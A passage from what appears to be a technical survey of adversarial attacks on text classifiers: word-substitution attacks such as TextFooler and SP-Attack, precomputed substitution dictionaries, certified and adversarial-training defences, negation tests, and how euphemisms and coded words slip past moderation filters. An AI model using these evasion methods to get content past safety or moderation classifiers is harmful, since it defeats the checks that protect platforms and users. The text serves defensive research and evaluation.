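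SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built on κ, tries the 50 words with the highest κ in every position of a sentence. It then uses fluency and similarity in meaning to the original to choose among the versions that change the label. It succeeded on 93.5% of the MR sentences that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 72.4% for TextFooler under the same similarity requirement. Estimating κ efficiently requires the classifier's internal parameters, which most evaders don't have, but Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could calculate the list of high-κ words and leak it.

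Their defence, SP-Defense, continues training the classifier on sentences with one word replaced and the label unchanged. In half of each batch, the program uses the classifier's parameters to pick a replacement likely to cause an error. The other half mixes original sentences, random replacements, and replacements typical of a different label. The table gives the results for BERT, with ρ estimated on test sentences.

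| Dataset | Accuracy, before and after defence | ρ, before and after | SP-Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentiment) | 87.7% → 87.5% | 77.2% → 83.1% | 93.5% → 61.8% |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 80.6% → 79.3% | 76.6% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% → 93.7% | 71.4% → 92.5% | 92.1% → 64.4% |

The defence lowers accuracy only slightly, but the attack still succeeds on more than 60% of the texts. On the MR sentences used for training, ρ rose to 99.8%, which means much of the gain did not carry over to new sentences. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the defence barely changed the attack's success rate on MR (73.2% before and 73.4% after).

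Applying this defence to emotion classifiers would carry a further risk, because it trains the classifier to keep the same label when one word changes. In a short angry comment, one word may be all that distinguishes anger from disappointment, and a classifier that has learned to discount single words could miss the difference.

### Substitutions without access to the target

TextFooler and SP-Attack need information that someone posting a comment is unlikely to have. Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022) tested a more realistic case in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*. A separate classifier, trained on different data, picks out the important words in a bullying message, and a language model proposes replacements. The attack produces up to five versions of each message without testing any of them on the target classifier.

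Six variants of this method lowered the F1 of a BERT cyberbullying classifier from 0.614 to between 0.436 and 0.520, and its recall from 53.7% to between 36.2% and 44.4%. A simpler program that made random edits and dictionary-based synonym swaps lowered F1 only to 0.598.

An evader without access to the target classifier can still do real damage, though much less than TextFooler did to the sentiment classifiers. Some of that damage may not reflect classifier errors, because word substitutions can reverse a message's meaning. Emmery and colleagues found antonyms among the top five candidates. In one example, "hate" replaced "like" in the message "I don't get why people like u", which turned an insult into something close to a compliment. A classifier would be right to stop labelling that message as bullying. The reversal had little effect on the automatic similarity score, which was 0.807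 compared with 0.809 for the language model's first choice of words.

Retraining on messages altered by one of the language models raised recall on the other kinds of substitution by about 16 percentage points on average. It also lowered F1 on unaltered messages from 0.563 to 0.538.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The same doubt applies to every success rate above, because an altered text is evidence against a classifier only if the original label is still right. Jin and colleagues had two people judge 100 TextFooler examples from MR, generated to attack one of the simpler networks. The labels people gave the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases, and the altered sentences scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1.

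Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) got much worse results in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. In one favourable film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, and most readers would probably agree. In another, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

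Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of the 2018 genetic algorithm 2.70. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People shown a mix of real and altered MR sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

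The wording of the question may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Jin and colleagues asked whether the sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

They then ran TextFooler's search again with stricter checks. The minimum similarity was 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and a grammar checker rejected any replacement that introduced an error.

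| Dataset | Success, original checks | Success, stricter checks | Meaning rating, original checks | Meaning rating, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |

On MR, BERT's robust accuracy is therefore about 77% under the stricter checks, compared with the 11.5% Jin and colleagues reported. Removing the grammar checker raised the attack's success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing the sentence check raised it to 28.7%, and removing the word check raised it to 52.9%. Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from replacements that were not close synonyms.

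A better search made little difference. With the same strict checks, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences, although it sent the classifier more than 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about a range of attacks. Most fooled the classifiers, but the language was often unnatural and the original label often no longer fitted.

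The strict figures probably understate how vulnerable the classifiers are. A similarity threshold rejects good replacements along with bad ones, so the 10.6% figure includes only the successful attacks that one program could find within a narrow filter. A person trying to evade a classifier can judge meaning directly and doesn't need the filter.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) tried to improve the filter in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They judged that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks should be thrown out for changing the meaning, and they blamed the sentence encoders. These networks learn mostly by predicting words or sentences from their context. Antonyms appear in the same contexts, so "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" can get similar vectors.

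Their replacement averages the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including one for emotion and one for Yelp reviews, so two sentences with opposite labels should get different vectors. They counted an attack as successful only if five annotators, on average, rated the meaning as preserved. By that measure, attacks using the new encoder succeeded 1.2 to 5.1 times as often as attacks using the older encoders. Their pass mark was the midpoint of a four-point scale, more lenient than Morris and colleagues' standard of 4 out of 5.

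Xu and colleagues also asked human raters whether the original labels still fit the altered MR sentences. The raters said yes for 69% of TextFooler's examples and 93% of SP-Attack's. If those samples are representative, TextFooler found a valid example for about half of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly (0.724 × 0.69), and SP-Attack for about 87% (0.935 × 0.93). These estimates are upper limits for a writer who wants to say the same thing, because a sentence can keep its label and still lose part of its message.

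The valid success rate on MR ranges from about 11% to 87%, depending on the attack, the evader's access and the standard for preserving meaning. TextFooler's published rates are too high, but sentiment classifiers do misclassify some text reworded with good synonyms.

### Synonyms of different strength

The problem is harder for emotion labels, because near-synonyms often differ in intensity. "Furious" and "annoyed" are both negative, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the correct sentiment label, but GoEmotions has separate labels for anger and annoyance. If an attack changes "I am furious that you lied to me" to "I am annoyed that you lied to me" and the classifier's answer changes from anger to annoyance, the classifier is right both times. Under SemEval-2025's rules, the same swap might not change the correct answer, because even low-intensity anger can count as anger. Whether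 the attack has succeeded therefore depends on the label scheme.

Morris and colleagues point out a similar exception. When the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change a sentence's correct label even though it keeps the meaning.

TextFooler's search would make this worse. When no candidate changes the label, the program keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. A good anger classifier should give "annoyed" a lower anger score than "livid", so the search would tend to choose the milder word. None of TextFooler's checks compares the strength of two words. The stricter thresholds may not solve this, since Morris and colleagues set them using judgments about meaning in general. People may well accept "annoyed" as preserving the meaning of "furious".

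A fair test of attacks on emotion classifiers would have people label the reworded text from scratch, using the same scheme as for the original. It would count an attack as successful only if their label stays the same and the classifier's changes. Such a test would need more raters than one for sentiment. The GoEmotions raters often disagreed, so a small panel could easily give a reworded comment a different majority label even if the emotion had not changed.

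## Training and certifying classifiers against synonym attacks

The usual defence against synonym attacks is adversarial training on altered texts. It makes known attacks fail more often, but a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that no change within a defined set can alter the classifier's answer on a given text. Researchers have tested both mainly on sentiment classifiers for film reviews.

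### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's score, which gives 0.11 for a score of 0.90 and 1.20 for a score of 0.30.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each text:

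min over θ of (1/N) Σₙ [ max over x′ in A(xₙ) of L(f(x′; θ), yₙ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the classifier f, L is the loss, and N is the number of training texts. Each text xₙ has the correct label yₙ, and A(xₙ) is the set of allowed versions of xₙ, including the original.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on a review as written, and 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30 on three versions with synonyms. Ordinary training uses the original review, whose loss of 0.11 leaves little to improve, while adversarial training uses the worst version, whose loss is 1.20. Once the parameters have changed, a different version may be the worst, so the program has to search again.

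That search is the hard part because a single review can have too many versions for any program to check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word, which gave the median IMDB review 10³¹ possible versions. Developers therefore approximate the maximum in one of two ways.

One defence is to run an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts and retrain the classifier with the altered texts added under their original labels. This is slow, because the attack may need hundreds of queries per text. Random synonym swaps are faster to generate, but they mislead the classifier less, so it learns less from them. When Jia and colleagues added four randomly reworded versions of each review to the training set, a small network's accuracy under a synonym attack guided by a genetic algorithm rose from 7.9%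 to 35.2%.

The other way is to alter the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the program can calculate which direction raises the loss fastest. It takes a few steps in that direction, keeps the total change below a limit ε, and then adjusts the parameters. This is much faster than searching for synonyms, but the altered embedding usually matches no real word. A small ε may also exclude the synonyms that an attacker would use, and a large one can destroy the meaning.

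### Combining paraphrases, synonyms and embedding changes

*MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines all of these changes. The program splits a sentence into phrases, and a language model paraphrases each phrase of two or more words. The program drops any result that a language model scores as less probable than the original sentence. It then replaces 35% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. In each round of training, the classifier gets one randomly chosen version of the text, and the program alters that version's embeddings in three small steps.

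A second term in the training objective penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the original and the altered text. This encourages the classifier to represent the two texts similarly as well as give them the same label.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews under three synonym attacks.

| Training | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4% | 43.7% | 11.2% |
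| Embedding changes only | 69.3% | 84.1% | 34.7% |
| MPAT | 84.9% | 86.0% | 79.6% |

MPAT did not reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews, which was 92.3% with it and 91.7% without it. The attacks may have been weak, though, since TextFooler reduced the undefended BERT's accuracy only to 43.7%, whereas Jin and colleagues had reduced it to 13.6% on the same dataset. Some of the attack success rates Zhang and colleagues report are also inconsistent with their accuracy figures, so the accuracies are safer to rely on.

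They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The figures below are again accuracies on attacked IMDB reviews. The last row comes from the main experiment under PWWS, which the other figures closely match.

| Changes used in training | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, synonyms and embeddings | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Synonyms and embeddings | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| Synonyms only | 72.1% | 80.3% |
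| Embeddings only | 70.4% | 23.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 60.4% | 44.5% |
| None | 59.4% | 21.6% |

Most of the improvement came from synonyms. Paraphrases alone hardly helped BERT, but they added about five percentage points when combined with the other two changes. Leaving out the paraphrases raised accuracy under attack from 86.7% to 88.3% for one network that sorted news by topic.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their attacks replace words, which favours training on replaced words. None of the attacks rephrased a whole sentence, so the experiment can't show whether training on paraphrases protects a classifier from someone who paraphrases. That question is more relevant to euphemism or neutral rewriting.

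### Proof by interval bounds

A classifier that withstands some attacks may still fail against others, so Jia and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered every combination of allowed substitutions without testing each one.

The simplest approach would be to treat all near-synonyms as one word, so that swapping them could not change the classifier's output. But near-synonyms form chains, and the meaning drifts along the chain. When Jia and colleagues grouped words this way, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

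Interval bounds can be used to certify a classifier's prediction against synonym attacks. For each word in the text, the program finds the lowest and highest values that any allowed substitute has at each position in its embedding. It then uses these intervals to calculate the lowest and highest values that each later step in the network could produce, up to the final score. The text is certified if the classifier still predicts the correct label in the worst case.

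An invented classifier illustrates this. It gives each word a number, adds up the numbers, subtracts 1 and calls a review negative if the result is above 0. "Dull" counts 1.2, and its substitutes "drab" and "boring" count 0.7 and 1.4, so its interval is 0.7 to 1.4. "Wooden" counts 0.9 and its substitute "stiff" counts 0.4, so its interval is 0.4 to 0.9. For a review with both words, the result must lie between 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1 and 1.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.3. This whole range is above 0, so no allowed substitution can change the label to positive. If "drab" counted only 0.5, the lower end would be −0.1 and the review could not be certified.

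A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and the method takes the worst value of each one separately. The resulting worst case may combine values that no single word has, so the bounds are conservative. Any text the method certifies is safe from every allowed substitution, but it may fail to certify some texts that are also safe.

Interval bounds also solve the search problem in adversarial training, because the program can use them to calculate an upper limit on the worst loss directly. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to lower a weighted average of that limit and the ordinary loss. On IMDB, their best network was certified on 74.2% of reviews and classified 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack. Its true robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy against the best possible attack within the allowed set, must lie between those figures. For the same kind of network trained on random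 synonyms, the limits were 0.3% and 35.2%, so its true robust accuracy is much less certain.

Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

The method does not scale well to large networks, because the intervals widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT the intervals become too wide to certify anything.

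### Proof by voting

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids that problem by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many random versions of a text, replacing each word with one drawn from a list of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels every version, and the most common label is the answer.

An attacker who replaces a word also replaces its list. But the lists for two synonyms overlap heavily, so most of the random versions could have come from either text, and the vote can't change much. For each word, let the overlap be the smallest share of its list that it has in common with the list of any allowed synonym. If an attacker may change every word, the share of the vote for any label can move by at most

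q = 1 − (product of the overlaps of all the words)

The answer is certified if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2q, since the attack could take q from one and give q to the other.

If only "dull" and "wooden" have synonyms in the sentence "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden", with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, the product is 0.855 and q is 0.145. If 85% of the random versions are labelled "negative", an attack could lower that to 70.5% at worst and raise "positive" from 15% to 29.5%. "Negative" would still win, so the answer is certified. If the vote had been 60% to 40%, the worst case would be 45.5% to 54.5%, and the answer would not be certified.

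Long texts are harder to certify because the overlaps multiply. With 20 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.97 for each, q is 0.456, and the correct label must lead by more than 91 percentage points. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 and don't affect q.

The proof applies to the voting classifier, not to the original one that labels each version. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so a certificate can be wrong, though the operator can set that risk at, say, 1%. The drawback is that the original classifier has to run many times on every text.

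The length of the word lists controls a trade-off. The table gives Ye and colleagues' results on IMDB with a small network.

| Words per list | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Longer lists overlap more, which strengthens the guarantee, but they also contain less closely related words, so the random versions lose the meaning of the review. With lists of 1,000 words, the classifier is much less accurate, though the guarantee covers nearly all the reviews it classifies correctly.

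Under the same conditions, the interval method certified 79.7% of reviews. With BERT, voting certified 87.35%, a very large improvement given that TextFooler had reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On a set of Amazon reviews, however, voting certified only 24.9% and the interval method 14.0%.

Later comparisons are less favourable to SAFER. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% in exchange for some robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, about seven percentage points more than the nearest competitor in its comparison. SAFER's original figure was 87.35%, so certified accuracy evidently depends a lot on the synonym lists and other settings, and figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

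### Words outside the list

A certificate covers only the substitutions in its list. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, BERT defended with SAFER had an accuracy of 84.9% on IMDB under TextFooler, which finds synonyms in much the same way as SAFER, but only 26.5% under BERT-ATTACK. This doesn't contradict the proof, because BERT-ATTACK gets its replacements from a language model and can use words outside SAFER's list, as can a person rewording a comment.

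Synonym lists pose a further problem for emotion classifiers, because near-synonyms such as "furious" and "annoyed" may need different labels. If they do, a certificate that swapping them never changes the prediction would prove that the classifier mislabels at least one version of the text. Developers would need lists that match words by emotional strength as well as general meaning.

Newer work mostly studies the same kind of attack. *CluCERT* (2025) extends certification by voting to large language models; it masks random words and fills the gaps with similar ones. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tests a training method on several kinds of network, including BERT, and *S-GBT* (2026) tests a certified defence on two older kinds. Both use IMDB and synonym attacks published between 2018 and 2020.

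*S-GBT* also measures "accuracy under attack" only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so this figure is one minus the attack success rate, not robust accuracy.

### A dictionary of damaging substitutions

An operator can back up any of these defences by limiting repeated attempts, but Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, 2025) found that an attacker can do most of the searching in advance.

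One attack program first attacks film reviews that contain common words and records which substitutions change a sentiment classifier's label. It scores each substitution higher the more it lowers the classifier's confidence, the more it contributes to the changed label and the more often it works, and lower the more it damages the meaning. It stores the scored substitutions in two dictionaries, one for positive and one for negative texts. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes, then undoes any that weren't needed.

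The table gives results against BERT on IMDB. E2A is an earlier attack that also learns from other texts in advance.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97.4% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 39 |
| Dictionary from a similar model | 97.7% | 31 |
| Dictionary from the target | 98.5% | 29 |
| Dictionary from the target, refined on 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.7% | 27 |

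The average query counts exclude the preparation, which takes many thousands of queries. If the attacker sent those to the target, an operator watching for unusual activity might notice them. The dictionary from a similar model is therefore more worrying, because the target receives only about 31 queries per review. Query counts also vary a lot between studies. Jin and colleagues' figure for TextFooler on IMDB was about ten times the one here.

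Five English teachers read 100 of the altered reviews and, on average, gave 95.6 of them the original label, so few of the substitutions changed the sentiment. But the teachers called the wording clunky and unnatural, and rated its similarity to the original at 3.6 out of 5, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required for preserved meaning.

The matching defence uses the dictionary in reverse. It corrects the spelling of an incoming text, looks for words that an attacker might have inserted, and puts back the words they would have replaced. If there are several ways to do this, the classifier labels each version and the defence uses the majority label. In a tie, the defence picks the opposite of the classifier's first label, on the assumption that a text with so many suspicious words has probably been altered.

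With this defence, BERT had an accuracy of 91.9% on unaltered reviews and an F1 of 97.4 on reviews altered by TextFooler. Its F1 was 92.4 under BERT-ATTACK and 88.4 under PWWS, where a rival defence did slightly better at 88.8. Enhos and colleagues acknowledge that the TextFooler result overstates the defence's effectiveness, because the dictionary came from a version of the same attack.

The defence reversed only 22.1% of the altered words. It restored the exact original in 78.7% of those cases, or about 17% of all altered words. It can still recover the right label because undoing one or two important substitutions is often enough.

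Its main weakness is that the dictionary has to come from the classifier it protects. When Enhos and colleagues used BERT's dictionary to defend a different kind of network, accuracy on unaltered reviews was only 62.3%, compared with 90.5% with the network's own dictionary. The attack transferred much better, succeeding against the same network 96.8% of the time with BERT's dictionary. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another, while an operator has to rebuild the defence for every model.

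### When a small change should alter the answer

Synonym defences train a classifier to give the same answer after a small change in wording. Negation is a small change that should often produce a different answer, and classifiers already handled it badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing one language skill at a time. A tester writes a template, such as "I didn't {love, like} the {food, flight}", and a program fills in the words to produce many simple sentences with known labels.

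The method has three types of test. The first checks that the classifier gets simple sentences right. The second makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping one place name for another, and checks that the answer stays the same. The third makes a change that should push the score in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint, and checks that the score doesn't move the opposite way.

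Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows the share of negated sentences that each system got wrong.

| Test sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
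| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The same systems were much more robust to misspellings. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of their answers, although the swaps were chosen at random and not by a search.

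The problem had not shown up in the usual tests, where BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the negated sentences in its film-review test set and RoBERTa 93.9%. Such sentences often contain other clues to the sentiment, whereas the templates contain little besides the negation. The figures for the services are old, and Microsoft's team planned to fix the errors it found in its own CheckList session, so the figures describe only the services of that time.

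La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the standard definition of robustness is too narrow for language. A classifier may handle every synonym swap in "the movie was good" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which no sequence of one-for-one swaps can produce. They propose "semantic robustness", which they define in terms of a linguistic rule. The rule turns a text into a set of new texts that contain some feature of language, such as negation, and an ideal judge supplies the correct label for each. If p is the classifier's performance on the original task and p′ its performance on the new texts, the classifier is semantically robust to the rule when

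average of p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The definition asks for correct answers, not constant ones. For "the movie was not good", a robust classifier has to switch from positive to negative.

They tested this on sentiment classifiers with templates for negation (the simplest feature), mixed sentiment, and sarcasm. Mixed sentiment combines praise and criticism, as in a bad film with a good actor, but leaves the overall verdict clear. They compared ordinarily trained small networks with small networks trained on interval bounds, where ε is the size of the change to the embeddings that the training guards against. The figures are accuracies, and guessing would give about 50%.

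| Classifier | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, ordinary training | 40% | 47% | 51% |
| Fully connected network, ε = 0.001 | 39% | 29% | 43% |
| Fully connected network, ε = 0.01 | 42% | 28% | 44% |
| Convolutional network, ordinary training | 38% | 48% | 48% |
| Convolutional network, ε = 0.001 | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| Convolutional network, ε = 0.01 | 47% | 45% | 17% |
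| BERT, ordinary training | 79% | 70% | 85% |

The small networks with ordinary training failed here even though they scored about 90% on normal film-review sentences. Interval training made the fully connected network worse at mixed sentiment and didn't help it much elsewhere. It significantly improved the convolutional network on negation, but only to the level of guessing. That network's sarcasm results varied so much between training runs that the averages mean little.

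This supports the claim that classical robustness doesn't bring an understanding of negation. It is weaker evidence about classifiers that resist synonyms, because the guarantees covered very small changes. The embeddings were about 3.17 across, so an ε of 0.01 is roughly 0.3% of that width and may be too small to include many real synonyms. By contrast, Jia and colleagues' intervals covered every word on a list.

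BERT did far better without any robustness training, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska attribute to the large amount of text it was pretrained on. It still got about one in five simple negations wrong. Its 85% on sarcasm is less impressive than it looks, because one of the templates asks someone to throw the film into the ocean, an openly hostile request that a classifier can get right without recognizing positive words used with a negative meaning.

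Training on examples of a linguistic feature, such as negation or sarcasm, helped some networks but not others. For an LSTM, it raised accuracy on negation from 48% to 64% but lowered accuracy on sarcasm from 56% to 48%. The convolutional and fully connected networks hardly improved on any feature. Each example needed a weight of 750 to have an effect among the ordinary training sentences. A weight of 500 had no effect, and a weight of 1,000 or more did harm.

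Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, made label-changing edits a general training method. Their program can turn "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" and switch the label from positive to negative, or join two texts with different labels and give the result a share of each label. They trained BERT on six sentiment and topic datasets, and training with label-changing edits gave the highest accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. Altered training data made the classifier more robust to existing attacks in 12 configurations, 11 of which included label-changing edits.

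Joined texts gave the most consistent gains in accuracy, so the results don't isolate the benefit of negation or antonyms. But they suggest that a classifier can become more robust without learning to ignore small changes. The developer of an emotion classifier could apply the same idea to intensity by pairing "I am furious that you lied to me" with "I am annoyed that you lied to me" and giving each its own label.

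## Euphemism and coded vocabulary

A conventional euphemism is a mild expression for an unpleasant subject that nearly every reader understands, such as "let go" for losing a job. A coded word is an ordinary word that a group uses in a second sense so that outsiders, or a filter, will miss the subject. In an invented example, the members of a forum call counterfeit watches "umbrellas". Once a filter learns the code, the group can switch to "teapots", but people keep using conventional euphemisms like "passed away" even after a classifier learns what they mean.

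Researchers differ on whether "euphemism" includes code words. *Recognizing Euphemisms and Dysphemisms Using Sentiment Analysis* (Felt and Riloff, 2020) excludes them because they conceal a subject without softening it. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) also excludes them, while *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) includes them. A published score for "euphemism detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test contained softened expressions, code words or both.

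### Why the scores fall

An encoder's pretraining text contains many uses of "let go" to mean "dismissed", so a classifier can represent that meaning fairly well. But the phrase is common in gentle or official writing, and the classifier probably links it less strongly to anger than it does "sacked". Some of the drop in anger score when "let go" replaces "sacked" may be correct, because a writer who picks the milder phrase may be less angry.

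A classifier's training text contains only the ordinary meaning of a coded word. The classifier therefore scores "They seized my umbrellas" roughly as it would a sentence about umbrellas, unless the surrounding words show that "umbrellas" means something else.

Coded nouns should do more damage to a filter that looks for a subject than to one that looks for an emotion. "I am furious that they seized my umbrellas" still contains "furious", whatever "umbrellas" stands for. A coded noun would lower an emotion score mainly when the plain noun it replaces conveys emotion, as the name of a weapon may convey fear. A conventional euphemism such as "not best pleased" threatens an anger filter more directly because it replaces the word for the feeling.

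### Recognising euphemism from sentiment

If euphemisms soften a subject, sentiment analysis might help identify them. Felt and Riloff tested this on phrases about firing, lying and stealing. Their program started with short lists of phrases for each subject and added others that occur in the same contexts in a large collection of news articles. After manual checking, they had 465 phrases. Three people rated each phrase from 1 (harshest) to 5 (most euphemistic), and the average rating determined whether it was classed as harsh, neutral or euphemistic.

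The first method looked up the words of each phrase in sentiment lexicons, including EmoLex. The second used only the sentences around the phrase. Its lexicon version classified a phrase as euphemistic if the share of positive sentences around it was more than 10 percentage points higher than for the subject as a whole. The table gives the average F1 over the three categories.

| Subject | EmoLex alone | Best combination of lexicons | Best method using surrounding sentences |
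|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Lying | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Stealing | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

EmoLex alone scored below the 0.19 to 0.20 that a program would get by always choosing the most common category. Sentiment is a poor guide partly because, as Felt and Riloff point out, a euphemism for a bad subject usually stays negative. "Be sick", for example, is still an unpleasant way to describe vomiting. Softening makes a phrase less negative relative to its subject, but a lexicon doesn't record how negative the subject was to begin with.

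The results for lying and stealing also suggest that people who use euphemisms write more gently in the rest of the sentence. Comparing texts with and without euphemisms would therefore mix the effect of the euphemism with the effect of the gentler wording around it. To measure the euphemism alone, one has to swap it for the plain term and leave everything else unchanged.

### Swapping in the plain term

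In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) compiled a list of "potentially euphemistic terms", so named because many are euphemisms only in some contexts. They collected 1,965 short texts from American web pages, covering 129 of the terms, and judged 1,382 of the texts to be euphemistic and 583 literal. They then scored the euphemistic texts with RoBERTa classifiers for sentiment and offensive language, replaced each euphemism with its plain meaning ("low-income" became "poor", for instance), and scored the texts again.

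On average, replacing the euphemism with the plain term raised the negative score by 54.6% and the offensive score by 30.0%, and lowered the positive score by 11.3%. These changes are relative to each text's starting score, so their effect on a filter depends on that score. If a filter's threshold is 0.5, a text that rises by 54.6% from 0.45 reaches 0.70, and the filter stops only the plain version. A text that starts at 0.04 reaches 0.06 and passes either way. Gavidia and colleagues don't report how many texts changed label, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect much better than its practical size.

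The effect also varies widely between terms. Replacing "between jobs" raised the negative score by 263%, but replacing "armed conflict" raised it by 3%, and replacing "dismissed" lowered it by 8%. Replacing "economical with the truth", the phrase in the constructed complaint about the money, raised the negative score by 49% and the offensive score by 158%, but the corpus has only one text with that phrase.

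No published study appears to measure how euphemisms affect the scores of a multi-label emotion classifier. The sentiment results suggest that euphemisms probably lower the scores for negative emotions overall, but some of those scores may not fall. "My father passed away" could keep a high sadness score because the phrase appears in so many condolences in the training data, and "they let me go" could score lower for anger but not for sadness. A sentiment classifier would show a lower negative score in either case. Gavidia and colleagues' paired texts could be used to test this directly if people labelled the emotion in both versions.

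### The cost of blocking a word with two meanings

An operator who treats known euphemisms as their plain equivalents may misread literal uses, since 58 of the 129 terms in the corpus also appeared in a literal sense. For example, someone can let go of a rope, and a person "between jobs" may be choosing between two offers. The corpus can't show how common each reading is, because Gavidia and colleagues took at most 30 examples of each reading of a term.

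Word bans are worse at sparing harmless posts when the banned words are coded, because a group picks such words for their innocent meaning. Suppose 1,000 posts a day contain "umbrella" and 20 of them use it to offer counterfeit watches. Banning the word would block all 20, but also 980 harmless posts, a precision of 2%.

The filter therefore has to use context to tell which reading is meant. Lee and colleagues set this task in a 2022 competition. They split Gavidia and colleagues' corpus into 1,572 training texts and 393 test texts, put the term in brackets, and asked teams to label its use "euphemistic" or "literal". The eight teams that described their systems had macro-F1 scores from 0.72 to 0.88, while answering "euphemistic" every time would have scored about 0.41. The best entry combined three versions of RoBERTa and classified the bracketed term directly instead of the whole text.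 One team used only the change in sentiment after a paraphrase, which was ineffective, partly because its program produced poor paraphrases.

A live filter must first find the expression, because no brackets mark it. It must also handle terms that were absent from its training data, whereas most terms in the competition appeared in both the training and the test texts. Keh (2022), in *Exploring Euphemism Detection in Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Settings*, asked whether the classifiers had learned what a euphemism is or had only memorised familiar terms. According to Lee and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 0.740 in his experiments on terms that were not in its training data and 0.825 after three examples, close to the ordinary 0.836. GPT-3, the large language model he tested, did badly.

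Human disagreement limits how high such scores can sensibly go. When five annotators labelled 500 of Gavidia and colleagues' texts, pairs of annotators agreed on average only 72% of the time. They often split over terms such as "disabled", which some people consider the standard word and others a euphemism.

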